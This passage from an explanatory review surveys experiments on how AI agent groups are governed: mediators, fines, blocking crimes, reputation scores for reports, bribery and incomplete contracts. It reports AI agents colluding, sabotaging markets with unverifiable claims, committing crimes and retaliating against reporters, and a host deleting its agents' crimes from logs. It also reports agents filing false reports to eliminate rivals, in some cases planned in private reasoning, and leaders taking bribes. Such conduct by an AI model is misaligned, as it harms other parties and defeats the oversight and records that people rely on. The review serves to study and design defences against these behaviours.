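| Court | Complaining costs 1 point, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Costly punishment | An agent can spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

The mediator charged nothing and handled 58% of the trades. An agent that intended to deliver lost nothing by using it. Contracts required the agents to propose, review and sign terms for each deal. The agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and they broke 21% of the contracts that fell due.

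Ng and Shen explain the poor result for costly punishment as second-order free riding, in which each agent leaves the punishing to others. This can't be the full explanation, because a punishment that nobody used would have left the market as it was. In the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived, agents that could punish earned 189 points, while agents that could only talk earned 318. Similarly, Ng and Shen say that the court's fees deterred agents from using it, yet agents with a court earned only 206 points in those rounds. Having these powers somehow made honest traders worse off, perhaps because agents used them against each other.

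The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. When they replaced the simple cheats with agents instructed to sabotage the market, honest agents' earnings under the mediator rose by 14% in their first version. They suggest that the saboteurs gave the others more chances to trade, but a change of that size could also be ordinary variation between runs. The regulator's lead over talk alone was only 7%, compared with the mediator's 127% lead over punishment.

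The sixth version of the sabotage instructions did the most damage, reducing honest agents' earnings by 13%. Saboteurs following it mentioned real trades, then added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents traded less with one another as a result, but the trades they sent through the mediator still went ahead.

### A written ban against a regulator

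Developers often try to control agents by writing rules into their prompts. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a regulator that can impose fines. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to sell, knowing that larger quantities would lower the price. The firms could collude by taking one product each, so that neither had much competition.

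This market ran 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules, the second had a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and the third had a regulator, a fixed program that monitored the quantities each firm sold. If a firm specialised too much or dominated a product for too long, the regulator first warned it, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

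This regulator is an example of the paper's broader framework, Institutional AI, which leaves the agents' goals alone and changes the rules and penalties they face. A public file lists every status an agent can have, what moves it from one status to another, and what penalty follows. The program can apply only the penalties in the file, and it records each one in a log that nobody can edit. A selfish firm should comply if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding, as with the inspector's fines in the token game.

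| | No rules | Written ban | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The average score with the regulator was about 1.3 standard deviations lower than with no rules and 1.2 lower than with the ban. The regulator reduced collusion in all six combinations of models the researchers tested.

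Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that the written ban failed because firms faced no penalty for ignoring it, so the instruction not to collude had to compete with the instruction to make a profit. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the ban's effect varied between models. With the ban, collusion scores fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for firms running on Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for firms running on GPT-5 Mini.

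Besides imposing fines, the regulator reminded each firm every round of its current status, the possible penalties and how to recover. These reminders may account for some of the improvement. The threat of penalties alone wasn't enough, because the regulator issued 427 fines over the 90 runs.

It is also unclear how much customers gained. The collusion score measures specialisation and dominance, which are among the signs that trigger the regulator. A firm could learn to avoid those signs without competing much harder. Profits fell by 16%, but paying fines would lower profits even if prices stayed the same.

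### Blocking crimes in a simulated town

A regulator that relies on fines works only if losing money changes how agents behave. Emergence AI built Emergence World, a simulated town whose agents work, talk, vote and can commit crimes. When all ten agents ran on a Grok model, the town became violent and every agent died within four days. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built their own version, CoordX World, to test whether enforcement would help. They used a newer Grok model for every agent, as a worst case. They ran four studies, with 79 runs in total, and registered their hypotheses before each one.

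The agents could choose from 39 actions, including four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Under prevention, a program blocked all four. Under deterrence, crimes went ahead, but a victim or witness could report them. If the system upheld the report, the criminal lost Influence, a score that determined how much agents earned from work.

The researchers compared two kinds of proof. With witness evidence, the system upheld accurate reports about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over the same crime, a rate of 6.5% for arson and up to 49% for intimidation. With a signed record of every action, it upheld all accurate reports.

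Prevention led to zero crimes because the program refused every attempt, a total of 124 over eight runs in the first two studies. Recording every action without using the records made no clear difference, with an average of 8.7 crimes per run compared with 12.3 when nothing was recorded. Preventing crime didn't guarantee a town's survival, as one of the three crime-free towns in the first study collapsed when its agents ran out of energy.

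In some runs the program allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and switched to punching. A block therefore has to cover every harmful action, including those agents rarely use. A program also has to be able to apply it reliably. CoordX could refuse a punch, but it couldn't detect whether a permitted message was misleading.

Deterrence had much less effect. In the second study, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there. The third study let them report from anywhere. Each figure below is a total over five runs. Runs lasted three simulated days in the second study and two in the third.

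| Enforcement | Crimes, reports at the station only | Crimes, reports from anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | – |
| Penalties, witness evidence | 267 | 154 |
| Penalties, signed records | 260 | 118 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | – |

When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of the crimes. The system upheld 92% of reports when it had signed records and 42% when it relied on witnesses, and crime was lower with signed records in four of the five pairs of runs. But the third study included no runs without enforcement, so it doesn't show that penalties reduced crime overall. Towns without enforcement in the second study had about 13 crimes a day, while towns with penalties in the third had about 15 with witness evidence and 12 with signed records.

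### Why the penalties didn't stop the main offender

One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Punished agents typically committed another crime within one simulated hour of a penalty. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that punishment may not deter an AI agent if the agent's instructions stay the same. One agent, Anchor, was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss. An agent with that goal might even count a penalty as a success.

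The penalties were also too small to deter an agent that cared only about Influence. An agent gained 80 points by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was upheld. The researchers estimate that with a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points with signed records and 34 with witness evidence, both less than the gain. To deter an optimising agent, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points with signed records, or about 500 with witness evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how such an agent would respond to an adequate penalty.

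The other nine agents seem to have responded to enforcement. In the second study they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness evidence and 9 with signed records. In the third they committed 28 with witness evidence and 11 with signed records. The agents also read in their prompts how reliable the proof was, which alone could have caused some of this difference. A group might therefore use penalties for most members and still need to block the few that don't respond.

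### When the enforcer cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action. For the fourth, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let the one that owned Anchor run the platform. When this host was honest, its program prevented all crime. When the researchers made it cheat, it let its own agents' crimes through and deleted them from the log. Anchor committed 71 crimes over five runs. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld 55 false reports that it had arranged against the other organisations' agents.

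In other runs the organisations had no central host. Each kept its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the one acting accepted it. The same cheats then produced no crimes and no false convictions. This result follows from the design, because the cheating organisation had no say over its own agents' actions. But it would also let any organisation block the others' legitimate actions, and the experiment didn't test that kind of cheating.

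The researchers expected the victims to stop complaining once complaints failed, or to retaliate. Instead, agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. They could have proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, but none did. Two days may have been too short for them to adapt, but developers can't assume that agents will notice or correct a corrupt institution.

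The four studies provide better evidence about how prevention works than about how AI agents in general respond to punishment. All the agents ran on one model, and one agent instructed to create conflict caused most of the crime. Each condition had only three to five runs, and results varied widely between runs. The agents also could not attack the enforcement system. Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol, and all three designed the language for its rules. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they published their code and data and reported every run.

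### Does punishment work on agents as it does on people?

Contributions rose greatly when Fehr and Gächter's players could fine each other. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the same public goods game to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Each agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player. In comparable experiments with people, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but among the models it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

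Without punishment, the models still gave between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens in the final round, while people gave about 3, so punishment had less to correct. But three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly punished low contributors more. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

This is weak evidence about current agents. The largest model was small by today's standards, and the program that processed the answers counted any it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a study of a different game in which costly punishment helped agents running on one model keep cooperating.

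Who punishes may matter more than whether the agents are human. In Teo's game and in the marketplace, agents had to decide whom to punish and use their own resources to do it. In the two-firm market, a program imposed fines under fixed rules, and collusion fell. Automated enforcement doesn't depend on agents choosing the right targets or being willing to give up resources, although someone still has to choose sensible rules.

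### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents could choose those rules themselves, as Ostrom's villagers did. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared rules that agents proposed and voted on with rules from an automated search. In one setting, a public goods game, six agents could each contribute up to 10 tokens a round to a shared pool and could pay to punish one another.

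The search tested many sets of rules in advance and kept those that worked best. The selected rules instructed agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who gave less. The agents that voted on their own rules preferred minimum contributions and general statements about fairness. One group adopted a 5% penalty for low contributions, but no group proposed that members pay to punish one another.

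Niranjani and colleagues think that groups are reluctant to write punishments that might apply to their own members. They observed this in 30 runs, but just ten of those were public goods games, the only setting with an action designed for punishing. The search also had an advantage unrelated to reluctance, since it could test its rules over many simulated games before the real one began.

The search's rules worked well only under the conditions it had chosen them for. The researchers varied how much the pool multiplied contributions, and scored each group on its productivity, its survival and how little its members harmed one another. The highest possible score was about 0.6.

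| What each token in the pool became | No rules | Rules the agents chose | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tokens | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 token | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 tokens | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

In the bottom row, every contribution destroys value, so the group does best if nobody contributes. The fixed rules still made agents contribute and punish those who didn't. Agents that wrote their own rules could see that the game had changed. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules found by a search and letting the agents amend them, but haven't tested this combination.

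Agents may also fail to adopt a rule that they know how to write. Rehm let agents change their laws while a shared lake was failing. One version was harsher than both the full lake and the gradually shrinking one, because the lake could eventually supply only 28 units of fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. A run counted as a success if nobody starved during the 12 rounds, even if the group had expelled a member. Groups without self-made laws never succeeded, and groups with them succeeded in only 2.5% of runs.

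The agents wrote each law as a short computer program. A checker ran it on a copy of the fishery and showed the likely effects, and the agents then voted. Across all three versions of the lake, catch limits made up 47% of the 2,171 proposals, and 35% of them passed. Laws whose preview named a member to expel made up 17%, and 1.6% of them passed.

The preview itself had a large effect on the votes. Rehm took an expulsion law from one of the games and had agents vote on different versions of it in a separate test. When the preview named the agent to be expelled, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would take effect only in a later round, so that the preview showed nothing, 55% were. A gap remained even when voters were shown the full program.

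Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the success rate in the harshest version only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance. Letting the agents reason for longer raised it to 27.5%, as did starting the group with a reserve of 100 units. The groups that reasoned for longer succeeded by reducing their membership, whereas ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five members, because they could pass laws to share it out. The reserve removed the need to decide who should lose, so it helped more than better voting rules could have.

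### What organisations and governments can control

An experimenter can give every agent the same rules, but a company can't do that with agents that belong to its customers or suppliers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much governance the interacting agents share.

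| Situation | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An internal system for processing claims | That organisation, on its own |
| Several organisations accept common rules | A shared marketplace | The members, through their agreement |
| No central authority | Agents that meet strangers on the open internet | Nobody alone; controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action |

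The report makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies who can address each risk. It advises organisations to work out which situation they are in before deciding whether to deploy an agent and which controls to use.

An organisation that runs every agent can remove dangerous actions, as the program in CoordX World did. It doesn't need a shared record, because an honest central host prevented crime just as well as one.

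In a shared marketplace, the members can agree on a mediator that completes trades, or on a regulator with published penalties. They must either trust whoever runs it or be able to check its decisions. The case of the cheating host suggests that each member should keep its own copy of the records, and that no member should judge complaints against its own agents.

Controls such as fines, expulsion and reputation are of little use on the open internet if an agent can come back under a new name. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the missing foundations, along with better ways to test how groups of agents behave. A single company can't create such standards, so the work falls to governments and standards bodies.

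Governments can also act on the organisations behind the agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that courts, contracts, liability and regulation still apply to the people who run an agent, even if penalties have no effect on the agent. In their fourth study, the cheater was the operator, and some complaints about Anchor came from agents in Anchor's own organisation. A court could penalise such an operator, but only if the other parties had records that the operator couldn't delete.

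## Where do rules and enforcement fail?

Fines, suspensions and courts work only if somebody reports offences, judges the reports and applies the penalties. An optimising agent can try to profit from any of these steps. Even honest enforcers can do harm by punishing the wrong people or by spending more than the extra cooperation is worth, and they can enforce only the rules that somebody thought to write.

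### False reports as a weapon

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let AI agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated settings. In the first, agents advertised products on social media and competed for users' votes. In the second, they ran rival chatbot services, and in the third, they fished a shared lake. The rules came from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising.

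Half of the agents in each group were misaligned. The researchers made some of these by training a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, which tends to make a model behave badly in unrelated tasks too. They made others by instructing a model to win at all costs, and some versions of the instructions included advice to misuse the reporting system.

In the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the game. The specially trained agents soon began reporting rivals that had followed the rules. In the advertising and chatbot settings, compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. The agents' training had not covered reporting, yet some wrote in their private reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors.

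In the fishery, the same kind of agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt explain that every rival in a market takes customers, so removing any rival helps, even one that follows the rules. In the fishery, the agents that overfish do the most damage to everyone else's future catch, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offenders. This may not be the full explanation, because removing a restrained neighbour would also leave more fish. Agents told to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too, and few agents were left after three rounds.

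### Judging reports by the reporter's record

One fix is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a small language model for these checks, which improved results in all 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. But agents that filed false reports faced no penalty and could try again in the next round. Removing any agent whose report failed the check solved that problem, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

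The system that worked most consistently keeps a reliability score for each agent. An agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a score of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. A newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the system checks the accused only when that total reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report is therefore enough to start a check. If k is 3, one rejected report halves the newcomer's score to 1/3, and a second halves it again.

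The penalties escalate so that agents can't make up for false reports by mixing in true ones. An agent with ten true and ten false reports would have a score of 0.52 if both kinds counted equally. If each false report counted three times as much as a true one, the score would be 0.28. With escalation added, it falls to 0.07, and the system practically ignores the agent.

The table shows how well each system singled out violators when the misaligned agents were the specially trained ones. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

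| System | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score, true and false reports count equally | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

For the same share of violators removed, the escalating system wrongly removed about half as many compliant agents as the simplest one. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters worked better against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot setting compared with 1.83 for the escalating system. The escalating system only reduces a false reporter's influence, and other agents still have to report it before it is removed.

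The problem of false reports is therefore fixable, at least while the checker is reliable. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test agents that tried to deceive the checker itself.

### Punishing people who contribute

People misuse punishment too. Fehr and Gächter's players mostly punished free riders, but Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that this isn't true everywhere. They ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in which each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

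Players in Boston rarely punished anyone who had contributed at least as much as they had. This "antisocial" punishment was common in Muscat, and in some cities players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. In the rounds with punishment, players contributed an average of 29% of their tokens in the least cooperative city and 90% in the most cooperative. Average contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, and in some cities allowing punishment did not increase cooperation.

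Revenge seems to be one cause. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but contributors were the most likely to have done it.

Antisocial punishment also weakens deterrence, as an inspector's mistaken fines do. Herrmann and colleagues found that free riders responded less to punishment in cities where antisocial punishment was more common.

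Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. This correlation doesn't show which causes which, and students in one city may not represent their country.

When a regulator can fine members only for breaking a published rule, as in the two-firm market, members have less opportunity for revenge. But if the regulator relies on members' reports, they can take revenge by filing false ones, so it still needs a way to check those reports.

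### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also weaken restraint that people already show. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents arrived after closing time. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. They dropped it twelve weeks later. The figures below are average late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the study's weekly counts.

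| | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | Next eight weeks | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late pickups rose in all six centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract stated when the centre closed but not what would happen if they were late. Parents who were often late might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and they remembered this after the fine ended. The paper's title suggests another explanation, that parents had felt they were imposing on the teachers, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

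The two explanations have different implications for optimising agents. A fine cannot reduce an agent's goodwill towards its partners if it has none, but the agent can still learn from a small fine that nothing worse will follow.

The study doesn't show that fines generally fail. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini think a very large one would have stopped late pickups. Small penalties can work too if people know that heavier ones will follow, as in the Japanese villages that asked minor offenders only for cash and sake.

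### What enforcement costs

A group also has to pay for enforcement out of what its members produce. Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026), in *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, modelled a government that taxes everyone and uses the money to pay cooperators a bonus. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with four others per round, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The government identifies each agent correctly with probability p, so it sometimes pays defectors by mistake. If a share x of the population cooperates, the bonus that makes cooperation as profitable as defection is

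4 × (1 + x) / (2p − 1).

When half the population cooperates, the government needs a bonus of 6 if it never makes mistakes, but 12 if it is right 75% of the time. The bonus must also be larger when more of the population cooperates, because a defector then meets more cooperators to exploit.

Better identification lowers the necessary bonus but uses money from the same budget. Vaccario and colleagues assume that each improvement is harder than the last and that perfect accuracy would be infinitely expensive. The highest level of cooperation a government can afford therefore involves some mistakes and falls short of full cooperation. In the simulations, a government that kept improving its accuracy until cooperation reached a target often ran out of money for bonuses, and cooperation disappeared.

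The model also has a tipping point. Defectors do damage that the government has to pay to repair, and a population with many defectors earns less and pays less tax. If too few people cooperate, the government can't afford the bonuses that would bring cooperation back.

This problem is less serious when cheats are easy to identify. In Törbel, anyone could see how much hay a neighbour had, so the limit on cows was easy to enforce. A group can often choose rules that are easy to check, which may help more than better monitoring.

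### Enforcers who live off the group

Enforcers also burden a group if they produce nothing. *Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities* (Vilela Mendes and Aguirre, 2009) models a group that begins with 20 members. Some work and punish shirkers, while the rest shirk when they can. As the group grows, members find it harder to watch one another, shirking spreads and the group collapses. Adding authorities, who only monitor and punish, can save it. With authorities capped at 20% of the population, output recovers and stays high.

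When they removed the cap, the authorities multiplied until the group collapsed again. A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that the authorities have stopped all shirking, that each worker produces 2 units at a personal cost of 1, and that everyone gets an equal share of the output. If authorities make up a share a of the population, then

- each worker ends with 2(1 − a) − 1
- each authority ends with 2(1 − a).

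Authorities always do better than workers because they share the output without doing the work, so their numbers keep growing and the group collapses. When authorities make up 20% of the group, a worker ends with 0.6 and an authority with 1.6. At 50%, a worker ends with nothing and an authority with 1. The group also collapses if the number of authorities is capped but each takes a growing share of the output.

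The researchers kept the authorities at 20%, and nothing in the model itself would hold them there. Vilela Mendes and Aguirre see democracy as one way to restrain rulers but doubt that it always works, because economic power can escape democratic control.

A computer program that applies fixed penalties avoids this problem because it takes no share of the output. But whoever runs the program can still cheat, as the dishonest host in CoordX World did.

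### Bribing an AI leader

Enforcers can also take payments from the agents they are supposed to punish. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public goods games in which one of five AI agents was the leader and could fine the others. In some games, members could offer the leader private payments with a note attached. The leader could take a payment and still fine the member who offered it.

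Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna fined free riders less if they offered a payment. When the leader's instructions mentioned only its own earnings, it fined free riders who offered nothing an average of 7.7 points and those who offered a payment 1.8 points. When the leader was instructed to put the group's earnings first, the average fines were 2.3 and 0.7 points.

The researchers also tested a planted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. In some games they let everyone see past contributions, payments offered to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. The table gives the group's average earnings per round. Without fines, a group would earn 50 if nobody contributed and 125 on average if everyone contributed everything.

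| Model, and what the leader should put first | No payments | Payments, private | Payments, public | Planted free rider, private | Planted free rider, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the group | 97.2 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, the group | 65.6 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

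In groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, members hardly ever offered payments, but Baltaji and Varshney found that leaders often imposed fines so heavy that they used up much of the gain from cooperation. Telling leaders to put the group first didn't help. Even when nobody could offer payments, Haiku groups whose leaders had those instructions earned less than groups whose leaders looked after their own interests.

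Disclosure clearly raised earnings only in groups with no planted free rider and a Haiku leader who put the group first. With the planted free rider, it lowered earnings for both models, although the drop for Luna groups whose leader put the group first could be due to chance. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that disclosure showed Luna members that bribery worked, and the members did offer leaders more once they could see this. In Haiku groups, seeing a free rider may have discouraged contributions, even when the leader punished the free rider.

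These members could see that a leader was corrupt but couldn't replace it or appeal its decisions, so the experiment tested disclosure without accountability. Ostrom's villages had both, because their monitors answered to the people they watched. The experiment also revealed everything at once, so it can't show whether publishing only the leader's decisions would have worked better.

### Rules that can't cover every case

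Even an honest, affordable enforcer needs a rule that fits the situation. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation that might arise. The day-care contract was incomplete because it didn't mention late pickups. Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the problem, and others because no court or program could verify which situation had occurred.

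Suppose a farmer can take extra water from a stream that also supplies her neighbour. In a wet year, the water is worth $2,000 to her and taking it harms nobody. In a dry year, it is worth $3,000 to her, but taking it costs the neighbour $5,000. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Both farmers know which kind of year it is, but a court can measure only how much water she takes. Their contract can therefore require her to pay the neighbour for extra water, but the charge must be the same in wet and dry years.

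The farmer should take the water in wet years and leave it in dry ones, which would give the two farmers a combined average gain of $1,000 a year. No charge would make her do this if she cares only about her own income.

| Charge | In a wet year | In a dry year | Average combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | She takes it: +$2,000 | She takes it: −$2,000 | $0 |
| $2,000 to $3,000 | She leaves it: $0 | She takes it: −$2,000 | −$1,000 |
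| Over $3,000 | She leaves it: $0 | She leaves it: $0 | $0 |

A charge high enough to stop a water user from taking water in a dry year also stops her in a wet one, because the water is worth more to her when it is scarce. The best contract loses $1,000 a year compared with the ideal, and an intermediate charge is worse than no charge.

### The theorem on incomplete contracts

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. In economics, mechanism design is the search for rules under which self-interested agents produce good outcomes. The paper's argument has five steps.

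1. List every situation that might arise and its probability.
2. Group together the situations that the rules can't distinguish. The rules must treat all situations in a group alike, as the contract does with wet and dry years.
3. Call a group "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all its situations.
4. Assume that, whatever rules the designer chooses, there is some chance of a situation in which the best outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, so self-interested agents won't keep to it.
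5. In those situations, self-interested agents achieve less than the best total. In all other situations they can at most equal it, so their average must fall short.

Improving the rules can't bring the shortfall arbitrarily close to zero. With a finite number of situations and actions, the average shortfall can take only a finite number of values, and the smallest is above zero.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, because an incontractible group doesn't always cause a loss. If the extra water in the example were instead worth $3,000 to the farmer in a wet year and $2,000 in a dry one, a charge of $2,500 would lead her to the right choice every time, even though the court still couldn't tell the years apart. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that every available set of rules sometimes fails. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the theorem's practical importance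 depends on how often the assumption holds.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails when a contract can cover everything that matters, or when it can make unlimited payments depend on the right outcome. If a court could measure the neighbour's loss, for example, the contract could make the farmer pay for it. A more elaborate contract might ask both farmers what kind of year it was and fine them if they disagreed. It would then be stable for both to answer honestly, but also for both to give the same false answer. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* first stated in its abstract that "no realistic mechanism" could eliminate the loss, but the conference abstract has "no common mechanism", which is easier to defend.

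### How prosocial agents close the gap

A prosocial farmer could do better because she knows what kind of year it is and cares what happens to her neighbour. Huang and colleagues describe a prosocial agent as one that maximises

its own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff,

where λ (lambda) is zero for a selfish agent and higher for a more prosocial one. In a dry year without a charge, taking the water gains the farmer $3,000 but lowers the total by $2,000. She leaves it if λ is above 1.5, which amounts to valuing a dollar of her neighbour's at more than 60 cents of her own. In a wet year she still takes it, so the two farmers get the full $1,000 average gain.

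Rules can reduce how much the farmer must care about her neighbour before she will leave the water. With a charge of $1,900, taking it in a dry year gains her $1,100 and costs the neighbour $3,100 after compensation, so she now leaves it if she values her neighbour's dollar at 36 cents or more. The charge is too low to stop a selfish farmer from taking the water, but it is enough to stop a moderately considerate one.

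Huang and colleagues tested the idea on five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Agents negotiated a contract, which a program enforced in some games and nobody enforced in others. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, each agent also chose how much effort to put in, which could not be checked under any contract. The table shows their scores, out of 100, for reaching the best joint outcome.

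| Instructions to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither instruction | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents usually cooperated where the contract could detect it but made little effort where it couldn't. When no effort was hidden, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. These results fit the theorem.

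The researchers told the agents in the bottom row to aim for the outcome being measured, so their near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The middle row is more surprising, because agents with neither instruction did about as well with an unenforced agreement as with an enforced one. They mostly needed to agree on what to do.

The researchers also used a version of the shared lake, where replacing all the selfish agents with prosocial ones kept the fishery going about four months longer on average. Enforced contracts didn't raise the total catch, even when the lake's growth was predictable and a good rule was possible. The agents set their limits too low and revised an inefficient contract in only 12% of the rounds in which they could have improved it.

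The theorem is about lost welfare and doesn't imply that a group with incomplete rules will collapse. In the stream example, the best charges leave the two farmers no worse off on average than if the extra water didn't exist. The theorem also doesn't show that prosocial agents can do without rules. In the experiment, enforcement raised selfish agents' scores from 0 to 39, which matters a great deal if some agents will always be selfish.

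Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a group of prosocial agents to collapse, and that it gains relative to them if no other exploiter competes with it. Similarly, in evolutionary models, selection removes altruists who help everyone alike. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI agents could inspect one another's code or instructions before agreeing to cooperate. But an agent's operator could change those instructions after the inspection, and many companies would refuse to reveal them. Prosocial agents that can't verify their partners' goals need either rules that restrain exploiters or a way to avoid them.

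## Can cooperators protect themselves without an outside authority?

Cooperators can punish exploiters themselves or refuse to deal with them, so they don't necessarily need an outside authority to protect them. But whoever punishes usually loses something by doing so, while all the cooperators benefit.

Suppose that a lone free rider in the token game has 44 tokens and the three contributors have 24 each. If one contributor spends 5 tokens to take 15 from the free rider, the free rider ends with 29, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. But the punisher ends with 19, while the other two contributors, known as second-order free riders, keep their 24 and benefit just as much if the free rider reforms. If the more successful behaviour spreads, contributors stop punishing, and free riding again earns more than contributing.

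The group could also punish contributors who fail to punish. But this also burdens whoever does it, so the group needs a further penalty for members who leave it to others, and so on. Nobody enforces the highest rule in the chain, so members can ignore it without penalty. The rule below it then goes unenforced, and each lower rule can fail in the same way.

### Farms that share their beer

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang uses a farming game to study whether AI agents could keep such a chain together. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each round pairs a barley farm with a hops farm. If both agree to trade, each gets beer, and if either refuses, neither does. Each farm then gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the surviving farms take over the vacant places in proportion to what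 they invested. Each new farm inherits the principles of the farm that took over its place.

Humans have no power in this game, so they get only what the agents give on principle. This problem is harder than ordinary cooperation because the agents get nothing in return. In the token game, a group of contributors becomes richer than a group of free riders, but farms that share with humans expand more slowly as a group than farms that don't.

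A farm that gives away half of its beer invests half a unit, while a selfish farm invests a whole unit. If every farm trades with every other and 40% of the farms change hands each round, selfish farms that start at 1% of the population are the majority after 15 rounds and make up 90% after 24.

### Why the highest rule gives way

Farms can defend sharing by refusing to trade with selfish partners, who then can't make beer. But a farm that shares and trades with everyone does as well as these enforcers when no farms are selfish, and better when some are, because it has more trading partners. The enforcers could add a second rule, to trade only with farms that also refuse selfish partners, and then a third rule to protect the second.

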